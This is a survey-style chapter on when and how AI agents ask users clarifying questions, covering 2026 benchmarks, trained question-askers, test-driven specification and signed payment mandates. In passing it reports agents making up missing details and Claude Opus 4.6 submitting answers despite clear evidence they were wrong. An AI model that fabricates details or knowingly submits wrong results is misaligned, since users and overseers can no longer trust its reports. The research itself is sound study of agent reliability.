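Asking for important information doesn't help if the user doesn't have it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this with reports of software faults. They removed information from the reports, which cut a coding agent's success rate from 43.8 to 23.7 percent, and then estimated how much each kind of information contributed to success. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. A description of the correct behaviour contributed less.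 The estimates are imprecise, so this order is tentative.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues argue that the information people most often leave out is not the information that matters most. In their text, expected behaviour is missing from 65 percent of badly underspecified reports and error information from 33 percent, but the two figures are swapped in their table. If the table is right, error information is both the most often missing and the most useful, which contradicts their argument.

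They next looked at which questions users could answer, counting a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. This is only a rough guide to what a real user knows. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as copying an error message, giving a version number or running a command. Unanswerable ones asked about the program's inner workings or called for speculation, such as which version would be "optimal". Dana, for example, could easily say whether the accountant still needs the invoices, but she might not know which retention policy applies to them. As models asked more questions, their success levelled off and a smaller share of the questions were answerable.

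Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these findings to train CLARITI, a small model that writes questions for a coding agent. Its reward gives equal weight to four criteria: the questions should ask only for information missing from the report, be specific to the problem, be answerable, and concern the kinds of information that matter most. Running the coding agent after every set of questions would have tested them more directly, but it was too expensive.

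| Questions from | Tasks solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | – |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | – |

CLARITI solved about three more of the 250 tasks than GPT-5, effectively a tie, but it needed 41 percent fewer questions. 26 percent of its questions were about error information, compared with 10 percent of GPT-5's.

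Answerability probably explains only part of this. For each model, only 37 percent of the questions were answerable. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed answerability from the reward, success fell to 24.4 percent, and they attribute the drop to harm from unanswerable questions. But the answerable share fell only from 37 to 34 percent, so something else probably contributed. An earlier version of the model had a slightly higher answerable share than the final one but asked half as many questions, and it solved only 24.2 percent of tasks.

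### Goals hidden in the person's own plan

Dana might not think to mention the invoices, but if the agent asked how she would do the job herself, she might reply, "I'd drag everything into the archive and check that the invoices are there." Her plan would reveal a goal that her instruction left out. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested whether models can infer unstated goals from the plan a user expects. Their example is a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays immediately from the current account, leaving the customer overdrawn. If it had known what the customer expected to happen, it could have worked out the unstated part of the request.

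The experiments used five standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and directing planetary rovers, with up to 100 variations of each. The model received some of a person's goals and the steps the person expected the robot to take. Those steps would not work because the person was wrong about the starting situation. The model had to list all of the person's goals without adding any.

None of the models asked a question on its own, but the prompt told them to name the goals, which didn't encourage questions. Sikes and Sreedharan then had the models write questions, which another model answered in the role of the person. For Gemma, an open model from Google, this raised the share of fully correct answers on the block problems from 13 to 42 percent. For Qwen, it lowered the share on the rover problems from 52 to 37 percent.

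Goals that the models made up may explain part of the decline. Gemma added goals the person didn't have in 17 percent of its answers before asking questions and in 33 percent afterwards. For Qwen, the figure rose from 11 to 36 percent. The simulated person sometimes gave false information, which may have misled the models, and sometimes listed the goals outright, which made the task too easy. Real people would answer differently, but an agent can also mistake things they say for goals. If Dana mentions that she usually renames files as she archives them, the agent might rename all 412.

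## How well do current agents ask?

The methods in the previous section add a mechanism to the model, such as a calibrated threshold or a trained controller, to decide when it should ask the user. In most agents, the model only has a tool for sending the user a question and must judge when to use it. Several 2026 benchmarks test this judgement by withholding information the agent needs, having a simulated user supply it on request, and recording whether the agent asked.

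### Obstacles that appear during the work

Dana's agent can't know that the office has two archive folders until it looks for one. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks around gaps that an agent discovers only as it works. Half are software repairs, and half are questions to answer from a database. Each task contains three to five "blockers", which can be missing information, ambiguous requests or contradictory requirements. One task asks the agent to count "quick pit stops" without saying how quick they have to be. Reviewers rejected any blocker that the agent could resolve by guessing or looking something up, and agents that couldn't ask solved at most 5 percent of the tasks.

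Trinh and colleagues checked whether the blockers emerge during the work by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without access to the databases. Its questions covered 11 percent of the blockers, compared with 61 percent when it could explore the databases. An agent that asks all its questions before looking at anything would miss most of the blockers.

Another model, which has the list of blockers, answers the agent's questions. If a question targets a blocker, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question".

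The benchmark scores this behaviour with Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose Dana's task has four blockers: whether to delete or archive, which archive folder to use, what makes a file "last year's", and whether to tell the team. An agent asks five questions, two of which target different blockers. Its precision is 2/5 = 0.40 and its recall is 2/4 = 0.50, so its Ask-F1 is 0.40/0.90 = 0.44. Another agent asks 50 questions, four of which cover the four blockers. Its precision is 0.08 and its recall is 1, so its Ask-F1 is 0.16/1.08 = 0.15. An ordinary average of precision and recall would put the second agent ahead, 0.54 to 0.45.

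Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same weight. In the earlier example, asking about deletion counts as much as asking about the team, although the deletion question would save Dana four times as much.

### With and without full information

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied at the start and then when it had to ask for them.

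| Model | Database: answers supplied | Database: had to ask | Ask-F1 | Software: answers supplied | Software: had to ask | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 22.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 32.1 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 44.5 | 84.7 | 5.3 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 57.5 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 29.9 |

The drop in solved tasks makes the asking look worse than it was, because an agent has to clear every blocker to solve a task. Opus 4.6 asked about 61 percent of the database blockers. If a task had four blockers and Opus had an independent 61 percent chance of asking about each, it would ask about all four in 0.61⁴ = 14 percent of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36 percent of the time, which is close to the 39.3 percent it scored.

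Newer models do much better. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' leaderboard for this test, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, listed Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7 percent, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, Gemini 4 Argon 62.0 and Claude Opus 5.5 59.0. These scores appear to be the share of all tasks solved in at least one of three attempts.

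Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, since Opus 4.6 scores 38 percent on the leaderboard but 24 percent in the paper. But GPT-5.4's score has hardly changed and is 56 points below GPT-6 Astra's, so much of the improvement is probably real. The best scores are now about as high as the spring models' scores when they were given all the answers. Newer models would presumably also do better with full information, so the gap may not have closed. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. The ranked score also doesn't show how many questions a model needed.

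### Three ways to go wrong

Trinh and colleagues used a model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs and found a different pattern in each family of models.

The GPT models seldom detected missing information and acted confidently on wrong beliefs. In one run, according to the notes supplied with a database, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to find "stable economic conditions". Giving these models the question tool barely changed how they failed, because they seldom identified a need for it.

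Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems than at acting on them. On database tasks with the question tool available, Trinh and colleagues classed 20 of the model's failures as pursuing the wrong objective or making something up. In eight of those, the model had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway. The numbers are small, but they fit the previous section's finding that models often don't act on doubts they can report.

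Gemini 3.1 Pro asked broad questions on the database tasks, an average of 6.6 per task, and only 36 percent of them targeted a blocker. Asking did help it act. Without the tool for asking questions, 56 percent of its failures in using other tools came from never taking the decisive step, compared with 18 percent when it could ask. But it then usually took that step with the wrong details.

### Training a model to ask

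Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it earned up to one more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

These numbers determine when a question is worth the user's attention. Leaving out the final reward, a question with probability *p* of targeting a blocker is worth asking if 0.3*p* is greater than 0.1(1 − *p*), so *p* has to be above 0.25. The model can ask almost three useless questions for every useful one and still gain reward overall. Including the final reward lowers the threshold. A developer who thinks Dana's time is worth more could raise the penalty for useless questions.

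Training improved precision, recall and the share of tasks solved on 30 new tasks of each kind. Models trained only on database tasks or only on software tasks also asked better questions about the other kind, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it can't resolve, whatever the subject. It may instead have partly learned what this benchmark is like, since every task has at least three blockers and an agent that always expects something to be missing will be right. A test that included complete instructions, where the agent should ask nothing, could distinguish these explanations.

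### What each question adds

Asking more questions doesn't always help more. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 underspecified variants. They ran agents on each variant to find out whether the omission mattered. Agents always failed on some variants, got mixed results on others, and reliably filled the gap themselves on the rest.

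On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tasks that use outside software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original tasks in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47 percent of the underspecified variants without asking and 78 percent when it could ask. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from asking, but GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs and Sonnet in 73 percent. Sonnet's gain per question was more than twice GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2's frequent asking also shows that not all GPT models ask too little.

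Pu and colleagues could change how often Sonnet 4.5 asked by adding a note about the user to its instructions:

| What the note said | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress on the task |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is working but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is sitting with you, waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

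With no note, the agent asked 62 more questions than it did with a note saying the user was busy, and this added 6.6 points. The next 80 questions added only 2.3. Dana could write such a note herself.

The agents' most common fault was combining several questions into one. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that this sometimes led agents to match the user's answers to the wrong questions.

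### Asking for approval

An agent may know what to do and still need permission. AppWorld-UL has 516 tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. In 306 of them, the agent has a single reason to contact the user, either because the request is unclear, because it is impossible, or because the agent needs approval. The other 210 combine two or three of these reasons. An agent needs approval when, for example, the user wants to hear from it before it buys an item whose price has gone up. If the user states this condition in the instruction, the task tests whether the agent remembers to ask, which Yue's agent failed to do.

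To succeed, an agent had to get the right result and ask every necessary question. The best agent overall, which used Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded on 61 percent of the approval tasks, 62 percent of the impossible ones, 50 percent of the unclear ones and 36 percent of the combinations. These rates don't show how often an agent spent money without permission, because an agent that asked and then made a mistake also counted as a failure.

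Chen and colleagues also varied what the user would reveal. An agent using GPT-5.5 completed 42 percent of tasks under the normal rules, 78 percent when it had all the answers from the start, and 13 percent when the simulated user refused to answer. Some agents didn't notice that a detail was missing, and others noticed but made it up. Some asked a good question, got a good answer, and then forgot a requirement from the original request.

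### When the answer arrives

For *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, published in May 2026, researchers at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how quickly an answer loses its value. They switched off the question tool in 84 of the LHAW variants and supplied the missing information themselves at a chosen point in the work. Their starting point is that an answer can't rescue work the agent has already committed to:

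value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*)

where *C* is the share of the work that already depends on the missing information. Suppose Dana's agent would delete everything by default, so that asking her at the start would save 20 minutes. If it has already deleted 309 of the 412 files when she answers, *C* is 0.75 and her answer can save at most 5 minutes.

The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, grouped by how far along the agent was when it received the information. An input is something the agent works from, such as a particular file or database.

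| Benchmark and missing information | From the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, limits | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

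On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but most of the benefit was gone 30 percent of the way through the task, and all of it by 70 percent. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, even a very late answer was better than none, probably because agents can revise code they have already written. This contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that any answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Each row is based on only 18 to 31 combinations of model and task, so small differences between columns mean little.

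For Dana, the order of the steps matters more than the percentage. Her answer is fully useful while the agent is only listing files, but becomes less useful once the agent deletes the first one. The agent should therefore ask before the first step it can't undo, however many actions it has already taken.

The researchers also ran 300 sessions on simulated office tasks in which agents could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But on tasks from the same office benchmark, Pu and colleagues had found that Sonnet asked in 79 percent of runs and Gemini 3 Flash in 32 percent. How often a model asks evidently depends heavily on the set-up, just as it depended on the harness in AM-Bench.

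### When a stated assumption will do

An agent that notices a gap can also state an assumption and carry on. Wen, Dong and colleagues studied this in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (October 2026), using deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They removed details from research questions and recorded whether the agents asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of having noticed. The table gives the percentage of runs in each category for the vaguest questions, as a range over three collections.

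| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | Didn't notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| Tongyi-DR | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

The reports covered much less of what the user needed, but their citations were about as accurate as before, so a user who checked only the citations would have found little wrong. One question was about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

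Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than reports from agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice the more serious gaps and overlook the ones that are easy to fill, so the comparison doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm. The scores also don't measure the main benefit of stating an assumption. A report on the wrong topic scores badly either way, but a user who reads "I assumed you meant bleeding in the lungs" knows at once what to correct.

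I think an agent can reasonably state an assumption instead of asking a question if the user will see it while it is still easy to correct. An agent that assumes Dana wants her files archived can tell her after it has finished, because she can still delete them, but if it assumes she wants them deleted, it has to say so in a plan and wait for her approval. With a research report, a wrong assumption usually just wastes the time the user spent waiting, which is acceptable for ten minutes' work but annoying for a whole night's. It is more serious if the user forwards the report without reading the assumption.

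The agent also needs some basis for its guess. Archiving is a sensible default, but if Dana asks it to send the invoices to "Chris" and her address book lists four people named Chris, any guess will probably be wrong. The agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for Dana's answer, by doing the steps that both answers require, such as listing the files.

### Users who always answer

All of these benchmarks use a simulated user to answer the agent's questions. This user replies at once, has a clear goal and never gets tired of answering.

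*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people who did the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users gave more information at the start and pushed back less when something went wrong. So real users probably leave more for an agent to ask about, and benchmarks that use simulated users may make agents look better than they are.

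Simulated users can also make an agent look less capable than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users overestimated an agent's success on moderately difficult tasks but underestimated it on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user shifted the success rate by up to 9 points. HiL-Bench's simulated user is stricter than most people would be. It addresses only one blocker when a question covers three, and it gives no answer when a question is too broad. Dana would probably say something useful in both cases.

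Benchmark designers check their simulated users. Chen and colleagues reviewed 312 replies and found only four wrong. This shows that the simulating model kept to its script, but not that people would behave as the script assumes. Some faults in simulated users are also hard to see from the agent's results. *UserProxyBench* (2026), which scores simulated users separately from agents, found that the simulated users' most common failure hardly affected the agent's score.

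Real users also change their minds, so an answer that was correct when the user gave it can later be out of date. In the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, a model labeled the user as having changed the goal partway through in 4.6 percent of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0 percent of the others.

### What questions do to real users

A search found no 2026 study that measures how often people skip an agent's question or answer it wrongly. The closest is *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a 180-person experiment that shows how answering an assistant's questions affects people's attention afterwards. It could not measure skipped questions or wrong answers because the assistant waited for every answer and offered two options each time, neither of them wrong.

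Each participant made three everyday decisions with an assistant's help, such as choosing a smart lock and having it installed. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. One of the assistant's three replies was sound, and the other two each broke a requirement shown on screen, for instance by allowing two weeks for an installation that had to happen within one week.

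| | No questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty replies in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, reviewed the replies more quickly and accepted more of them, including faulty ones. Some of this is reasonable, because their replies matched the preferences they had just given and so gave them less to object to. People in the other group may have rejected some faulty replies because the replies didn't suit their taste. The difference in how often people named the error could also be due to chance.

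A comparison within the group that answered questions gives stronger evidence. These people named the error in 37 percent of faulty replies when the assistant hadn't asked about the topic of the error, but in only 23 percent when it had. They seem to have assumed that the assistant had dealt with any topic it asked about. If Dana's agent asks whether to archive the files and then picks an archive folder that the accountant can't open, she may be less likely to notice that mistake than one in something the agent never asked about.

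## How can a person's requirements be drawn out and written down first?

A user's answers can get lost in a long conversation, as Yue's instruction to wait did, so the agent can collect them into a specification. The system interviews the user or shows them cases to judge, writes down what it learns, and then compares the plan or the result with that record. Dana's specification might say "Move last year's files to the archive, leave the templates, delete nothing." If the agent then tries to run a delete command, a simple program can block the command without asking her.

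### Interviewing the user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had a language model conduct the interview. They called the method generative active task elicitation, or GATE. It is "active" because the model chooses what to ask next based on the answers so far, and "generative" because it writes its own questions instead of picking them from a list. They tried three kinds of query:

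| Kind of query | Example from the study, about valid email addresses | What it might be for Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases to judge | Should the system accept "user_name-123@example.org"? | "A colleague corrected a 2019 template last June. Should I archive it?" |
| Yes-or-no questions | Should there be a limit on the length of an address? | "Does anyone outside the office still need these files?" |
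| Open questions | Which special characters should an address allow, and where? | "What does your team use this folder for?" |

Li and colleagues describe the aim as keeping a weighted sum low:

α × effort of specifying + β × disagreement between the system's choices and the user's

The weights α and β set how much each part matters. A long interview may reduce disagreement but take more effort than it saves. In the experiments, every interviewee had five minutes, so the comparison was mainly about disagreement.

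Each of the 388 participants worked in one of three domains: which online articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a form should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants, and others wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from the interview or the paragraph.

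The interviews led to better predictions than the paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten on a measure that also rewards learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions also led to better predictions than the paragraphs in all three domains, though the advantage in the domain about stealing bread could be due to chance. People found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less so.

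For email addresses, predictions made with the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. This may be noise, but some participants had described their preferences wrongly. One wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" and later accepted an address ending in ".edu". Dana might likewise say "archive everything from last year" and then object when she sees a template on the list.

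GATE is now mostly of historical interest because its interviewer was a 2023 model told only to ask something informative. Li and colleagues suggested that later systems could choose questions by measuring uncertainty. The 2026 methods described earlier, such as CLEAT, go further by estimating how much an answer would improve the result. PISTA adds a record that users can edit.

GATE records a person's requirements as a conversation. Checking whether a new case fits them requires a model or a person, because a program can't compare a list of file moves with an answer like "I suppose we still use some of those."

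### Accepting and rejecting tests

A test is something a program *can* check. It gives an input and the output that the user expects. TiCoder, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2022, has a model write the tests and the user accept or reject them. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe the steps. The user asks for a program, and the model writes several versions of it along with a set of tests. The system runs every test on every version and shows the user the test that divides them most evenly:

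score = smaller group / larger group

The test divides the versions into those that pass it and those that fail it. If the user accepts the test, the system discards the versions that fail. If the user rejects it, the system discards the versions that pass. The system repeats this with the remaining versions, then returns those that are left along with the accepted tests.

Suppose a model writes four programs to find the files from 2025 that Dana wants archived. Each row of the table is a proposed test, which a program passes if it archives the file in that row.

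| File | Goes by last change | Goes by creation | Accepts either date | Looks for "2025" in the name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template.docx (created 2019, changed June 2025) | archives | leaves | archives | leaves | 2/2 = 1 |
| Invoice 2025-12.pdf (created December 2025, changed January 2026) | leaves | archives | archives | archives | 1/3 |
| Budget 2026.xlsx (created and last changed November 2025) | archives | archives | archives | leaves | 1/3 |
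| Minutes 2025-03.docx (created and last changed March 2025) | archives | archives | archives | archives | 0 |

The system asks about the template first. Dana says it should stay, which rules out the first and third programs. The remaining two programs treat the budget differently, so the system asks about that next. Dana wants to keep this year's budget in the folder, which leaves only the program that looks for "2025" in the name.

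That program is consistent with both of Dana's answers, but it will leave "Invoices/March.pdf" behind because the name contains no year. If she had been asked about such a file, her answer would have ruled out this last program too, and the model would have had to write a better one.

Like other methods that rank questions by information, TiCoder ignores how much the user would lose from each mistake.

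### How well people judged the tests

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers. Each did three short tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. The assistant had five programs, only one of which was correct, and participants had to identify the correct one or say that none was. In the first version, they saw all five programs immediately. In the second, they first judged two proposed tests, and in the third, they supplied the expected outputs themselves.

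| | Programs only | Judged tests | Supplied outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The only statistically significant change in correctness was the rise from 40 to 84 percent. Both kinds of test significantly reduced mental load, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

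Correct answers to the tests removed only one or two of the five programs. This raises the chance that a blind guess is right from 20 percent to at most 33 percent, so having fewer programs to read probably explains only part of the gain. The tests also gave people concrete examples to reason from. The study favoured TiCoder in one respect, because the researchers had picked tests they knew would expose some of the wrong programs.

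People found it easier to judge a proposed output than to supply one. In one task, the program had to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who was shown 0 accepted it, but half of those who had to work out the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

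A wrong answer makes the system discard every correct program and then offer only wrong ones. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

TiCoder was also tested on two collections of programming exercises, with a simulated user who knew the right solution. On one collection, GPT-4's top program was correct for 67 percent of exercises before any questions, 82 percent after one question and 84 percent after five. The paper's abstract gives an average gain of about 46 percentage points within five questions, but the gains in its results table average only about 34 points, even when the simulated user also corrects wrong outputs. In that table, the three strongest models gain 16 to 22 points.

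These gains depend on somebody checking the tests. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the first paper on TiCoder, the system's first proposed test matched the user's intent for only 61 percent of the exercises in one collection and 73 percent in the other. An agent that passes tests it wrote itself may have misread the request in the same way in both the code and the tests. Newer models presumably write better tests, but they can still make this mistake.

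### From tests to formal specifications

Lahiri (2026), who also worked on TiCoder, places it in a broader research programme in *Intent Formalization*. Intent formalization means automatically translating a user's informal requirements into statements that a computer can check. In Lahiri's example, "remove duplicates", applied to the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or removing every number that occurs twice, which gives 1, 3, 4.

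A test specifies the correct result for one list. A contract states a condition that every result must meet, such as "each number in the result occurs exactly once in the original list", and the computer checks it each time the program runs. If the contract is more formal, a tool called a verifier can try to prove that the condition holds for all possible inputs. The most complete specifications are detailed enough for software to generate the program from them.

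More complete specifications rule out more mistakes but take more work to write and check. Lahiri reports that contracts written by models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of Java projects. 3DGen, a system that uses the most complete kind of specification, produced verified programs for reading 20 standard network formats.

Specification-first coding tools take a less formal approach. With GitHub's Spec Kit, developers organise the work around requirements written in ordinary language, which makes it easier to trace code back to the reason for it. Lahiri objects that these requirements are still informal, so no program can verify that the code meets them. "Keep anything the accountant may need" would be a reasonable line in such a document, but a program would need something more precise to check, such as "Every file under Invoices must be in the archive afterwards, with its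 contents unchanged". The informal line is still useful, because Dana is more likely to notice a mistake in it, and a second model could judge the plan against it.

*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a research review, suggests that a test-writing system ask the user only where the expected behaviour is ambiguous and store the answers with the tests. The review also proposes comparing this with having users approve every test, to find out how many errors the extra interruptions prevent.

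It is unclear how well any of this carries over to agents. Most of the results Lahiri describes are for small, self-contained functions. Real software also has side effects, meaning it changes things outside itself, and Lahiri lists specifying these as an open problem. The whole job of an agent like Dana's is to make such changes. She is also changing an existing folder, so the specification has to cover what should stay the same.

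*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes specifications for the behaviour of agents themselves. It notes that the same run can produce several different logs, and that programs monitoring those logs may reach different results about whether the agent broke the specification. Suppose Dana's agent must follow the rule "delete nothing", and it archives a file by copying it and deleting the original. A program monitoring the log of commands would find a deletion and report a violation, while one monitoring a log of where each file ended up would find only a move.

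### Signed mandates for purchases

Shopping is easier to specify, because a purchase has a seller, a list of items and a price. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, is meant to let shops and payment companies check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives the example of a shopper who wants a jacket in a certain colour if its price falls below a set amount. In AP2's first version, an "intent mandate" recorded the rules for a purchase the agent would make alone, and a "cart mandate" recorded the actual purchase.

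Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open standards. Lumar, a company that assesses how ready websites are for agents, dates the donation to April 2026. Google released version 0.2 the day it donated the protocol, adding payments made while the user is away, according to its post *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*.

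Version 0.2 has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Each can be open, which means it sets limits on a future purchase, or closed, which means it covers one particular purchase. AP2's *Flow Examples* go through a purchase made while the user is away:

1. The user tells the agent what to buy, and the agent turns this into a set of limits.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the limits to the user, who confirms them, for instance with a fingerprint. The trusted surface then signs the open mandates.
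3. The agent later fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it. The agent signs closed mandates tied to that exact description, so nobody can change the cart afterwards without being detected.
4. The merchant checks the cart against the limits in the open Checkout Mandate, and the payment provider does the same for the payment.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* bars language models from running the trusted surface and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. An agent that misreads its instructions, or that an attacker has taken over, therefore can't use persuasion to get past the limits. If the merchant can't tell whether a limit has been met, it can send the purchase back for the user to approve directly.

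In an example from AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, the user has authorised one pair of shoes, red or blue, and one pair of socks. A cart with the blue shoes and the socks passes, but one with both pairs of shoes and no socks fails, as does one with only the red shoes. A cart with the right shoes, the socks and something extra also fails, because every item in the cart has to match an item the user authorised.

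This check is about as mechanical as a check of intent can get, but it starts only after the agent has worked out what the user wants, and AP2 leaves that step to the agent's developers. Suppose Dana asks for toner for the office printer and the agent lists a cartridge for a similar model. If she confirms it without comparing the model numbers, her signature is valid, the cart matches the mandate, and the wrong toner arrives. The mandate is then also evidence that she authorised the purchase.

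There is little evidence yet of how mandates work in practice. Lumar found early pilots but no verified production use by third parties as of 28 July 2026. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to show the parties to a card payment what a consumer authorised.

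### Checking the specification

As the toner order shows, the central difficulty with specifications is that a check proves only that the result matches the specification. Somebody still has to find out whether the specification matches what the user wants. Lahiri says only the user can ultimately judge that. But software can find some of the faults first, by testing the specification on results known to be right or wrong. A specification is *sound* if it accepts the right results, and its *completeness* is the share of wrong results it rejects.

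Suppose the first rule in Dana's specification is that no file from 2025 may remain in the shared folder. The second is that every file must still exist, either there or in the archive. The third is that only files from 2025 may move. Somebody tries the rules on four wrong results:

| Wrong result | First rule only | First two rules | All three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old file left behind | rejected | rejected | rejected |
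| All the old files deleted | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| Invoices lost on the way to the archive | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| This year's files archived too | accepted | accepted | rejected |
| Completeness | 1/4 | 3/4 | 4/4 |

An agent can satisfy the first rule by deleting everything, even though the rule sounds like a fair summary of Dana's request. Experts overlook similar gaps. In one of Lahiri's examples, a program had to list the elements that two lists share. The specification required everything in the output to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", but an empty output always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements. An automated completeness check found the gap.

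Even a perfect score is only as reliable as the results used for testing. Dana's three rules together still allow the agent to archive last year's templates, which her team uses every week. If she says the templates should stay, the specification is also unsound, because the first rule rejects the folder she wants. No automated check could have found this from four examples written by someone who didn't know about the templates.

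### When the user's criteria change

Dana may not have thought of the templates either until she saw them on a list. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that people often work out their criteria only while judging results. They studied how nine practitioners who use language models in their work used a tool called EvalGen. The tool suggests criteria for a model's outputs, which the user can edit, and writes checks for each one. Meanwhile, the user grades some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best agree with those grades.

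In the study, a model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. As participants graded its outputs, their criteria changed, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added criteria after seeing a kind of mistake they hadn't expected, and some reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants first required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this only of most entities.

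Writing a criterion down did not always settle what it meant. Several participants wanted no hashtags in the output, so EvalGen wrote a check that looked for the "#" symbol. This suited a participant who wanted "#Nike" to appear as "Nike", but not one who wanted Nike left out altogether when it appeared only as a hashtag.

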